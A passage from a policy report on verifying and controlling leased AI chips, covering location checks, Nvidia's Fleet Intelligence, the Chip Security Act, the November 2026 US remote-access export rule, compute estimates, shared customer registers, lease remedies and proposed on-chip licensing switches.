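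Operators can deceive inspectors as well as instruments. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that someone can pass an audit by sending the real servers elsewhere and showing replicas that don't work. IAPS notes that video is easier to stage than a visit, and that an operator could use AI to create the footage. Signed replies help here too, because an inspector in the hall could ask each server for one, which a replica couldn't give, while seeing that the server was in the right building.

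Each method also reduces the work the other requires. An inspector who checks a random sample will probably miss a gap of only two servers. With a list of chips that had stopped replying, the inspector could go straight to those two rack positions. A smaller random check of the other positions would still be worthwhile, in case someone had copied keys.

Seals are most useful for chips that are switched off, such as spares and machines awaiting an export licence. A broken seal shows that somebody opened the crate, though not what they took. A sworn statement makes a named person answerable for a false list and may make that person easier to prosecute, but it doesn't detect anything by itself.

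### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Researchers have tried timed replies on the H100. *Near-Term Verification Methods* calls the prototype rudimentary but successful, and Transformer reports that it used servers from Google's cloud as landmarks. H100s can therefore sign and answer challenges using hardware they already contain. But the researchers were cooperative, so the demonstration did little to test whether the method works against an operator who wants to cheat.

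By December 2025, Nvidia was developing its own version, an optional software update that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. This became part of Fleet Intelligence, a service for managing large numbers of chips. Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings on power, temperature, use and location to a central dashboard. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reported at the launch that the service couldn't disable a chip. She thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to use it.

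NVIDIA (2026) presented the service in May mainly as a way to monitor and optimise a fleet's activity. But in early November, it reportedly told Southeast Asian cloud companies that they must enrol in it to become official partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which follows Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners must enrol too.

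On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a wider requirement, under which some neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on The Register, instead says the Fleet Intelligence requirement covers all neoclouds outside the United States.

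Nvidia says the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is ten times the Johor fleet, but even if each chip were worth two and a half H100s, 100,000 would be less than 2% of the world's supply at the start of 2026. The number also doesn't show which chips are enrolled, and operators with nothing to hide have the least reason to avoid enrolling.

Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain exactly how auditors would verify location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedure. Presumably Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a company that failed to comply. That threat would matter much more to a growing neocloud than to a shell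 company that planned to buy only once.

The H100s in Johor may get a weaker form of the check. TecnoAndroid writes that Fleet Intelligence runs on Hopper, the H100's generation, but that only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations have its cryptographic attestation. CafeF, however, writes that every Nvidia data-centre chip has a certificate that signs the readings. The prototype suggests that the H100's hardware can sign replies, but it is unclear whether Nvidia's service uses this capability. Without a signature, the check would rely on the operator's own server to report accurately on the chips.

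The provider would also need a contractual right to the results. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, and a lessor that bought the chips from Nvidia has even less claim to it. The Johor lease should require the operator to keep the service running and share the location results, and it should provide for another check if Nvidia withdraws the service. The lease need not give the provider the usage readings, which could reveal much more about the operator's customers.

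### The Chip Security Act

American law does not yet require location verification on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would do so. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored a matching bill in the House. The main terms of the original bill, as described in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* and MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, were:

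- Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on controlled AI chips before their export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country.
- Exporters would have to tell BIS if their chips had gone somewhere other than the intended destination, or if someone had tampered with them.
- The Commerce and Defense departments would study other security mechanisms during the following year, then review the latest ones annually for three years and decide whether to require any.
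- The Commerce Department would recommend ways to make export controls more flexible, also annually for three years.

The bill does not require timed replies. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group that supports the bill, says companies could use periodic audits for sites without a network connection. It also says companies would do the checking themselves, and would then have to show that the chips were in authorised places.

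The reference to transfers within a country could matter as much to a lessor as the export rule. If the Johor provider took back its chips after four years and leased them to another Malaysian company, the transfer might trigger the requirement even if the chips had arrived before the law existed. Chips that stayed with the first operator would apparently not need the mechanism.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the bill was in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted to keep it there. The White House had discussed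 the export-control measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

Congress had still not passed the measure on 3 December 2026. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted Darrell West of Brookings, who thought the defence bill a promising route because President Trump wanted the military spending in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass as high as 65%, though not necessarily this one. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress takes office on 3 January, so supporters would then have to start again.

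### Objections to the bill

Much of the industry opposes the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, two trade groups, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 to ask for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece by a former congressman, quotes the semiconductor association's description of the required mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Critics also say 180 days is far too short, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

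Supporters reply that the first version needs no new chip. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, according to the company's own documentation. By one IAPS estimate, Nvidia could deploy a system in as little as six months. The original bill required only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day it became law, so the Commerce Department could accept modest ones.

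Nvidia's November requirement has made it harder to argue that location checks aren't feasible on its own recent chips, since a company is unlikely to make customers use a tool it thinks can't work. Other chipmakers and owners of older hardware may be less ready. There is still little evidence that location checks on anyone's chips can withstand a determined cheat. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticizes the bill for not specifying what should happen if someone breaks the chip's protected environment or sends false signals.

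The security objection is that attackers or the US government could use any new remote function to access the chips. Nvidia has promised chips with no backdoors or kill switches. Beijing summoned the company's representatives in July 2025 to discuss location tracking and other alleged security risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

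CAIS Action Fund answers that the bill expressly does not require mechanisms that could hinder how a chip works, such as kill switches. Timed replies neither need a kill switch nor expose the data that a chip is processing. A foreign customer might still worry about firmware that it can't fully inspect, and about what the US government will ask for next. The second worry has some basis, because the bill orders further studies. CSIS notes that the bill leaves more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after those studies instead of ruling them out.

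The former congressman's main argument in Townhall is commercial. He voted in 1998 to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules, which damaged the industry Congress had meant to protect. He fears the same will happen with AI chips and cites Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

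The satellite case is a reasonable warning about how customers react to export rules, but the Huawei figures are weak support for it. They count shipments inside China, where American controls and Beijing's own policy both favour Chinese chips, so they are not evidence of whether a buyer in Malaysia would reject a chip because it reports its location. That buyer already faces a licence requirement. If location checks sped up licensing, the buyer might prefer a chip that had them, which is presumably why the bill also asks for recommendations on loosening controls.

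Someone also has to act on the results. Transformer describes BIS as severely short of enforcement resources. If a system covered a million chips and 1% of them failed to respond for ordinary reasons on any given day, the bureau would have a list of 10,000 chips. It would depend on companies to explain most of them before its own staff looked at any. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips. A lessor has a steadier reason to check, at least while its chips are worth recovering.

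## Measuring capacity and finding large-scale use

A chip can pass every location check from its assigned rack in Johor while an undisclosed customer uses it to train a model. In the earlier example, such a customer had 4,000 of the 10,000 chips for six months. To detect this, the provider needs to know how much computing the customer bought, what kind of work the chips did, and who the customer was. Ordinary records show the amount fairly well, but a customer can disguise its work and its identity.

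### Calculating the amount of computing

The number of operations that a group of chips performs is

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, and utilisation is the share of that peak it achieves on the customer's work. The hidden customer in Johor had 4,000 H100s for about 182 days, or 1.57 × 10^7 seconds. At 40% utilisation, that comes to

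4,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.57 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations,

which is two and a half times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

A provider that bills for the chips knows their number, their model and the rental period. It has to estimate utilisation, but it can calculate the maximum number of operations by assuming 100%. The customer could have done at most 6.3 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. At the 16-bit speed, it would have passed the EU threshold at any utilisation above 16%. The provider can therefore tell from the bills alone that the customer could have trained a model that a regulator would want to know about, but not whether it did, since running a popular chatbot uses up operations too.

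### What training looks like from outside

During a large training run, the chips repeatedly stop calculating to pool their results. An observer can detect this pattern without reading the customer's data, because power meters and network switches record only how much power and traffic pass through them.

The exchanges are large. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, and many copies of it work on different examples at once. At two bytes per weight, each copy produces 200 gigabytes of corrections per round, and sends nearly 400 gigabytes when the corrections are pooled by a common method. By comparison, a million 1,000-word chatbot replies total about 6 gigabytes of text.

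| Signal | Large training run | Everyday use of finished models | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved, and for how long | One big block on a fast network, for weeks or months | Many small groups, with more in use when demand is high | A popular service may also reserve thousands of chips for years |
| Power | High day and night, with brief dips across the whole block | Rises and falls with users' waking hours | Overnight batch jobs run steadily, and dummy calculations can fill the dips |
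| Traffic between chips | Heavy and regular across the block | Mostly within small groups | Scientific simulations, or very large models spread over many chips |
| Traffic with the outside | Large transfers of data at the start, then fairly little | A constant stream of requests and replies | The customer can send meaningless traffic |

Some training no longer fits the second column well. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from those that score well. Producing the attempts is the same work as answering users, so a large part of the training run can resemble everyday use.

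Power readings can also help check the number of chips if the provider doubts the operator's records. An outsider who estimated the Johor cluster's power with Epoch AI's margin of error, a factor of 1.4, would put the cluster at between about 7,100 and 14,000 chips. A meter on the hall's own power supply would be far more precise.

Even accurate software for recognising training would raise many false alarms, because most large rentals are innocent. If a cloud company has 2,000 large rentals a year, and 20 are training runs that customers should have declared but didn't, software that is right 95% of the time would find 19 of the 20 but also flag 99 of the other 1,980. It would probably do worse against a customer who was trying to hide. Its results are therefore more useful for deciding which customers to question than for proving what anyone did.

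A company that rents out chips in its own building can collect all these readings itself, but the Johor lessor would need a clause in the lease to get them. Monthly totals for each large customer would be enough for the formula and reveal much less than a reading every second.

### Counters and signed readings

Chips also contain counters that record how busy their parts are, which would let the provider measure utilisation rather than guess it. Nvidia's standard "GPU utilisation" figure is the share of time that any program was running on the chip, so it can read 100% while the chip does very little arithmetic. Counters for the arithmetic units, the memory and the links between chips are more informative. Training tends to keep the arithmetic units busy on every chip in the block, whereas a chip generating text often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

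The operator could alter the readings before passing them on. Attestation, in which the chip signs a statement with its built-in key, would make this harder. Today's attestation mainly confirms which chip signed the statement and whether it runs approved firmware. A signed record of months of use would need new firmware and secure storage for the running total. The provider would also need a signed total from every chip in the schedule, or the operator could leave out the busiest ones.

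AI governance researchers have also discussed having chips occasionally save a short fingerprint of the weights they are working on. If the developer later described its training run to an inspector, the inspector could repeat a small part of it and see whether the fingerprints matched. This would be much better evidence than a power reading, but it would require the developer's cooperation and a way to protect the developer's secrets during the check.

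Measuring a chip's use can conflict with keeping its data private. The H100 has a confidential-computing mode that hides a customer's data even from the operator. This mode also turns off the performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer information about the data. A bank that insists on confidential computing may therefore be asking for the same setting that someone hiding a training run would want. A signed monthly total of the chip's use might satisfy both the bank and the provider, since it would be too coarse to reveal much about the data.

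### The November 2026 rule

US export law now requires many suppliers and data centres to find out who uses large amounts of computing. The requirement comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule that took effect when it appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026 (document 2026-23529). An interim final rule binds exporters before the usual comment process has run (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). The public can comment on this one until 19 January 2027.

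The rule adds a section, 744.24, to the export regulations. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The companies, called "listed companies" here, are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which follows TechCrunch, the embargoed countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others.

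Law firms have described the rule's other terms in detail, among them Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster:

- Capacity at linked data centres counts together. Sites are linked if they share resources and workloads over a network "as a unified whole", and a digital connection is enough.
- A later change of use counts as a transfer. If a data centre starts giving listed companies access above the limit, it needs a licence, even if the chips arrived before the change and never move.
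- Access for a customer from elsewhere can count too, if that customer trains models for a listed company or supplies models to one.
- Suppliers must obtain information about the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including who owns or controls them.
- Data centres that already provide "significant" computing to listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".
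- The requirement doesn't apply to access used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.
- Building the chips into a foreign-made product doesn't take them outside the rule.
- BIS can notify individual companies that particular shipments need a licence.

BIS will consider applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply unless it says otherwise, according to National Law Review.

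The licence requirement for Malaysia, described earlier, is a separate part of the rule. It also covers Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it applies whatever the chips are for. The stated reason is a heightened risk of diversion, and the government can add other countries. The monthly reports required under the exemption for American recipients must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS could use these reports to total the capacity an American cloud company has received in Malaysia, but not to determine how heavily the chips are used. The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement, which Holland & Knight describe as an exemption for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

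The 12 million limit covers only the first two terms of the compute formula, the number of chips and their peak speed. A listed company that rented 10,000 H100s for two days would be far over the limit, but could perform only about 7 × 10^23 operations at 40% utilisation. One that rented 700 for four years would stay under the limit and could perform fifty times as many operations. Leaving out rental time is still understandable, because an exporter can count chips before shipping them but can't know how long a customer will use them.

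It is less clear whose capacity to count. WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster refer to access by "companies", which suggests adding up the capacity of all of a data centre's listed customers, while National Law Review refers to access by "a company". Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit if counted together but not if counted separately.

The recommender exemption would be hard to enforce from outside. Training a recommender system on thousands of chips can produce much the same power use and network traffic as training a language model. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify, so a customer that used its chips both to rank videos and to train a chatbot would lose the exemption. The data centre would probably have to inspect the customer's programs to detect this, or else rely on the customer's word.

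The rule also seems not to cover data centres in the United States, since their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 10,000 chips in Texas from an American cloud company, much as CNAS recommended.

### What 750 H100s can do

An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by the bit length gives a TPP of about 15,800. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip is twice as fast at half the bit length. Twelve million TPP is therefore about 760 H100s (TechCrunch gives about 750). If a newer chip is two and a half times as fast, about 300 are enough to reach that total.

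Over 90 days, or 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, 750 H100s at 40% utilisation do

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. It can also be compared with the ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and with their estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model in mid-2024. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, also from 2025, took around 5 × 10^26.

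| Threshold or model | Operations | Time for 750 H100s | Time for the Johor cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the draft treaty | 10^24 | 39 days | 3 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, estimate | 4 × 10^24 | 5 months | 12 days |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 13 months | 29 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, as reported | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years | 110 days |
| California's frontier law | 10^26 | 11 years | 9½ months |
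| Grok 4, estimate | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years | 4 years |

A listed company that stayed under the limit at one data centre could not train a leading model there in any useful time. It could adapt someone else's published model or train a narrower one, for example in biology, and both may matter for safety. A data centre the size of the Johor cluster could do much more in the 90 days. If it already served Chinese customers and continued until the February deadline, its chips could do 3.1 × 10^25 operations before it needed a licence.

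WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which the new rule formally rescinds. Under an exception in the older rule, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. The old limit applied to a buyer's yearly deliveries, though, while the new one applies to the capacity that listed companies can use.

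The older rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The government never enforced this requirement, and the November rule removes it.

### Who the customer is

The rule works only if suppliers learn things that customers may want to conceal. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't protect itself by avoiding the subject. According to Holland & Knight and WilmerHale, a supplier will be presumed to know of a prohibited use if a data centre can't or won't explain who its customers are. National Law Review and A&O Shearman instead describe the refusal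 as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. Either way, a cautious supplier would stop the sale until it had an answer.

The hidden customer in Johor, with 4,000 H100s, has access to about 63 million TPP, five times the limit. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, the operator needs a licence. If the parent is Malaysian or American and the customer does no work for listed companies, the data-centre control doesn't apply, whatever the customer trains.

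The clause on indirect customers could be very broad. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation as covering a customer that is "providing SI models to a D:5 company", where SI, for "super intelligence", is the government's new term for AI and D:5 is the group of embargoed countries. Read literally, this would include a Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to run a language model and sells access to a Chinese retailer. The data centre would then have to know who the start-up's customers were, which the start-up might consider its most valuable commercial secret.

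Finding the ultimate parent can also be hard. A customer can rent through a new company whose registered owner is a lawyer or an employee, and a data centre lacks the powers of a court or tax office to find the real owner. Banks face the same problem, and their checks could help, because a hidden customer still has to pay somehow. But on the day the chip rule appeared, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau proposed easing its requirements for those checks. Bureaucracy Times reports that banks would verify owners according to risk, instead of having to do so by default for every new account. That might save banks a lot of pointless work, but it could leave a data centre with less information than its supplier now expects it to have.

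### BIS's authority

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over this kind of business by extending export controls to the use of controlled technology through cloud computing services. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. WilmerHale noted in November that it had not become law. Like the Chip Security Act, it will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

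BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. WilmerHale treats this as a reason to doubt that existing law authorises every part of the November rule. The ban on shipping chips to a data centre with a known prohibited use looks fairly conventional. A challenge seems more likely to succeed against the requirement that a foreign operator get a licence before taking a new customer, because the operator ships nothing. BIS answers this by treating the change of use as a transfer. WilmerHale also found that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licences due within 90 days would lift.

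BIS also claims that part of the ban dates from October 2023, when its regulations began restricting exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says this always covered chips whose exclusive or primary remote user was such an entity, and it defines primary as using more than half of a data centre's computing. The hidden customer in Johor uses 40%, so the older restriction would not cover it, but it would if the customer used 5,001 chips, just over half. BIS advises companies that broke the restriction to report themselves. The National Law Review predicts that this will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable.

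### Capacity split among providers

A customer that wants more than 750 chips can rent them from several companies. Suppose a listed company rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers. Each provider supplies about 11 million TPP, which is under the limit, and sees a medium-sized customer. The 3,500 chips together could reach the EU threshold in 83 days if they worked as one cluster.

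They would work less well over the slower links between sites. If this halved their speed, the run would take about 165 days. But the customer could avoid most of the exchange between sites by training the model at one site and using the others to test ideas or produce examples for it to learn from.

If the customer joined the sites in one training run, the sites might count as linked data centres, since the definition includes digital connections. The five providers might then be in breach of the rule without knowing it, because each would see encrypted traffic going to an address outside its building, which ordinary customers also produce.

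Operators could similarly use separate sites to stay under the limit. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves listed companies from the rest. This is sensible compliance advice and could make customer checks easier. But an operator that kept its sites unconnected could also give listed companies 700 H100s at each of 14 sites, almost matching the Johor cluster without exceeding the limit at any site. BIS has the power to notify the operator that further shipments need a licence, but it would first have to notice the pattern.

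A company could also split its use among subsidiaries that rent from the same provider. If five subsidiaries each rented 700 chips from one data centre, and staff there failed to connect them to their parent, the data centre's records would show five unrelated customers.

### Shared reports and their cost

The providers could detect a customer that splits its use among them by reporting to one body. Each would report any customer that used more than a certain number of chips, along with the customer's ultimate parent, the chip model, the number of chips and the dates. The body would add up the reports for each parent, so the five reports of 700 H100s in the example would total 3,500.

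The reporting threshold has to be well below the number of chips that concerns the regulator, because a customer can split its rentals among providers. With a threshold of 100 chips, a company would need 36 providers to rent 3,500 without appearing in any report, and work spread over that many small sites would be slow. But at the H100 rental price Nvidia gave for March 2026, 100 chips rent for only about $170,000 a month, so the reports would include university groups and young companies. A threshold of 500 chips, the same as in the draft Johor lease, would apply to customers spending about $850,000 a month or more. A customer staying below it would need eight providers to rent 3,500 chips and 21 to match the Johor cluster.

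Even a report without technical details can be commercially sensitive. If a rival learned that a start-up had reserved 3,000 chips for four months, it could guess that a new model was coming. A cloud company that saw the reports could approach its competitors' best customers. The reports should therefore go to a public agency or an independent body, never to other providers, and a delay of a month or two would remove some of their commercial value. But a run on a large cluster could finish during that delay, so the recipient might want immediate reports above a threshold of perhaps 5,000 chips.

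Providers could also withhold the names at first. They would replace each parent company's name with a code that they all calculated in the same way, and the body would ask for a name only when the total for one code became large. However, company registers are public, so anyone who knew the method could calculate the code for every company and match the codes to names. Adding a secret key to the calculation would prevent this if a third party held the key. Codes would not reveal hidden ownership, because two shell companies with the same owner but no visible connection would get different codes.

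A register that covered only one country could miss a large customer that spread its use across providers in several countries. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. That would help the Malaysian government estimate how many chips each site has and how busy they are, but it would not identify the customers. American suppliers have to collect information about the customers of the data centres they supply, and BIS can ask to see it. Each government would have part of the information, and Malaysia might reasonably hesitate to give Washington its data centres' customer lists without getting something in return.

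A register with a 500-chip threshold seems worth the intrusion if those conditions hold, because it would cover few small customers and make splitting considerably more trouble. It would still record only rentals, so it would miss any model that the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute train on their own chips.

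## Cutting off and repossessing hardware

Suppose an audit in Johor finds that an undisclosed company is using 4,000 of the 10,000 chips, and the operator won't name it. The provider owns the chips and can prove a breach, but the servers are still running in the operator's locked building. Getting them back could easily take six months, and although turning them off would take only minutes, an ordinary lease doesn't give the provider a way to do that.

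### From breach to redeployment

After a breach, the parties to an equipment lease usually go through a similar series of steps. At most of them, somebody other than the provider can slow things down:

| Step | What the provider needs | Who can block or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Evidence that would persuade a court, such as payment records or missing serial numbers | The operator, by withholding records or refusing entry |
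| Notice | A written notice that names the breach, delivered as the lease requires | The operator, by disputing the facts |
| Time to cure | A way to check whether the operator has fixed the problem | The operator, by fixing part of it |
| Suspension | A right to suspend and a working switch | The operator, if it controls the hall; a court |
| Termination | A default that the operator hasn't cured, and perhaps the consent of the provider's own lenders | A court, or an insolvency administrator |
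| Court order or self-help | Proof of title and default | A local court, the landlord, or a guard at the door |
| Removal | Access, technicians, crates and an export permit | The landlord or the host government |
| Redeployment | A new user and any licence for the transfer | American or Malaysian licensing officials |

The first difficulty is the time allowed to cure a breach. Varilease's lease gave Velo3D 20 days to fix many breaches, which is sensible for something like a late insurance certificate. In Johor, the same term would let the operator keep its undisclosed customer for another 19 days, end that customer's contract on the twentieth, and report the breach as cured. The customer's 4,000 chips could do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in those 19 days.

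The lease could instead let the provider suspend the affected chips as soon as it gives notice, with the cure period running while they are off. The provider should have this right only for a short list of breaches, such as moving chips, hiding a customer or blocking an inspection. The ordinary cure period is enough for a late payment, because the operator can make up the loss by paying with interest.

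Suspending the chips by mistake would be expensive, because the operator earns about $226,000 a day from all 4,000 at Nvidia's March 2026 price of about $2.35 per chip per hour. An operator would reasonably insist on compensation for a wrongful suspension and on a quick ruling, perhaps within two days, from an expert both sides had named in advance.

Termination ends the operator's right to use the chips, but the chips keep running. It may also end the operator's duty to send serial-number lists and admit inspectors, just when the provider most needs the lists, unless the parties have agreed that those duties continue until the last chip is returned.

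### The computing done during a delay

At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the Johor cluster does 4 × 10^18 operations a second. Multiplying that by the length of a delay gives the computing that somebody can finish before the chips stop:

| Delay | What might take that long | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The provider closes an account at its own site | 1.4 × 10^22 | 0.14% |
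| 1 day | A chip's daily permission to run expires | 3.5 × 10^23 | 3.5% |
| 20 days | The operator uses its full time to cure | 6.9 × 10^24 | 69% |
| 30 days | A chip's monthly permission to run expires | 1.0 × 10^25 | 104% |
| 180 days | The provider recovers the servers through the courts | 6.2 × 10^25 | 622% |

The assumed 180 days consist of 20 days to cure, about four months in court, and 40 days to get a permit, pack and remove the servers. A cooperative operator could return the servers in a month or two, but a determined one with good lawyers might keep them for more than a year. In 180 days the cluster could do over 4,000 times as much computing as in an hour, which is more than Meta reported using to train Llama 3.1 405B.

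All of these delays start when the provider acts. By then, the undisclosed customer may have had its 4,000 chips for six months, enough for 2.5 × 10^25 operations. A cut-off doesn't affect a model that the customer has already copied elsewhere. If the audit comes late, whether the delay is an hour or 180 days matters mainly for the customer's next model.

### Suspending a service

A provider that rents out chips in its own building can close the customer's account, or disconnect or turn off the servers the customer is using. It needs a contract that allows this and staff who know which servers those are. The customer can ask a court to restore the service, but its work stops in the meantime. Under a lease, the provider has to go to court to get the hardware back, and the customer can keep using it until the case is resolved.

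The Johor lessor could ask for a login to the controllers that switch the servers on and off remotely, but the operator could change the passwords or unplug the controllers' network cables. The landlord could cut the power if it had agreed to beforehand, but it would want protection against a lawsuit by its tenant, and might be unable to cut off one hall without affecting others.

Suppliers that can disable a customer's system remotely have sometimes done so to collect debts. In October 1990 the software company Logisticon dialled into computers at Revlon, the cosmetics firm, and disabled its warehouse software during a payment dispute. Revlon sued, saying this had stopped shipments from two distribution centres. The companies settled, so no court decided whether Logisticon had the right to do this. An operator negotiating a chip lease has good reason to ask whether the lessor could use a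 safety switch in a payment dispute.

### Withholding software and support

A chipmaker can also refuse to supply updates, repairs, spare parts or new chips. The chips the operator already has can still run on their existing software. If 5% of the Johor chips failed each year and the operator couldn't replace them, about 97.5% would still work after six months. The operator would probably suffer sooner from a lack of security fixes, or from being unable to run new software that needed a newer driver, but neither would stop a training run already under way.

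Withholding new chips matters more to an operator that expects to grow. In November 2026 Nvidia paused some orders from data-centre operators in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). One source described the pause as a stopgap until the US government explained how companies could get licences. The pause also covered firms that build Nvidia's chips into servers, but operators with American owners appeared to be exempt.

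That was a response to new export rules, not a punishment for breaking a lease, but it shows a weakness in the threat. An operator that already can't buy new chips has little to lose by offending the chipmaker. It also has more reason to keep the H100s it has, because its customers have fewer alternatives.

### Chips that need a licence to run

A chip could also be built to stop working unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks in each AI chip. Every block controls some small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data, and follows the same procedure:

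1. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work.

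The authoriser turns a chip off by not renewing its licence. Petrie prefers this to sending an "off" signal, because a signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place and has no network connection. A fresh random number for each licence prevents the operator from reusing an old licence.

A security block would need about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks hold only a public key, which can check a licence but can't create one, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it. To unlock the chip, the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Focused ion beams can edit circuits, but most common ones can't work accurately on transistors as small as those in current AI chips, and the attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits per chip.

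Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret project with a budget of perhaps $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Withstanding a government that possesses the chips is a more ambitious goal. The easiest attack might be on the signing key instead of the chips. Anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together, keeping backups in different places and using different keys for different batches.

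Nobody has publicly demonstrated a chip with these blocks. Petrie bases the size estimates on small circuits that other engineers have published, and the security argument on an analysis of possible attacks. Ansari classes on-chip metering, including this design, as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari also sees a weakness in spreading the blocks over the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them, while Petrie regards that spread as the main protection. An attacker would presumably find any one block easier to reach, but would have to reach thousands. Only tests on a real chip could show which matters more.

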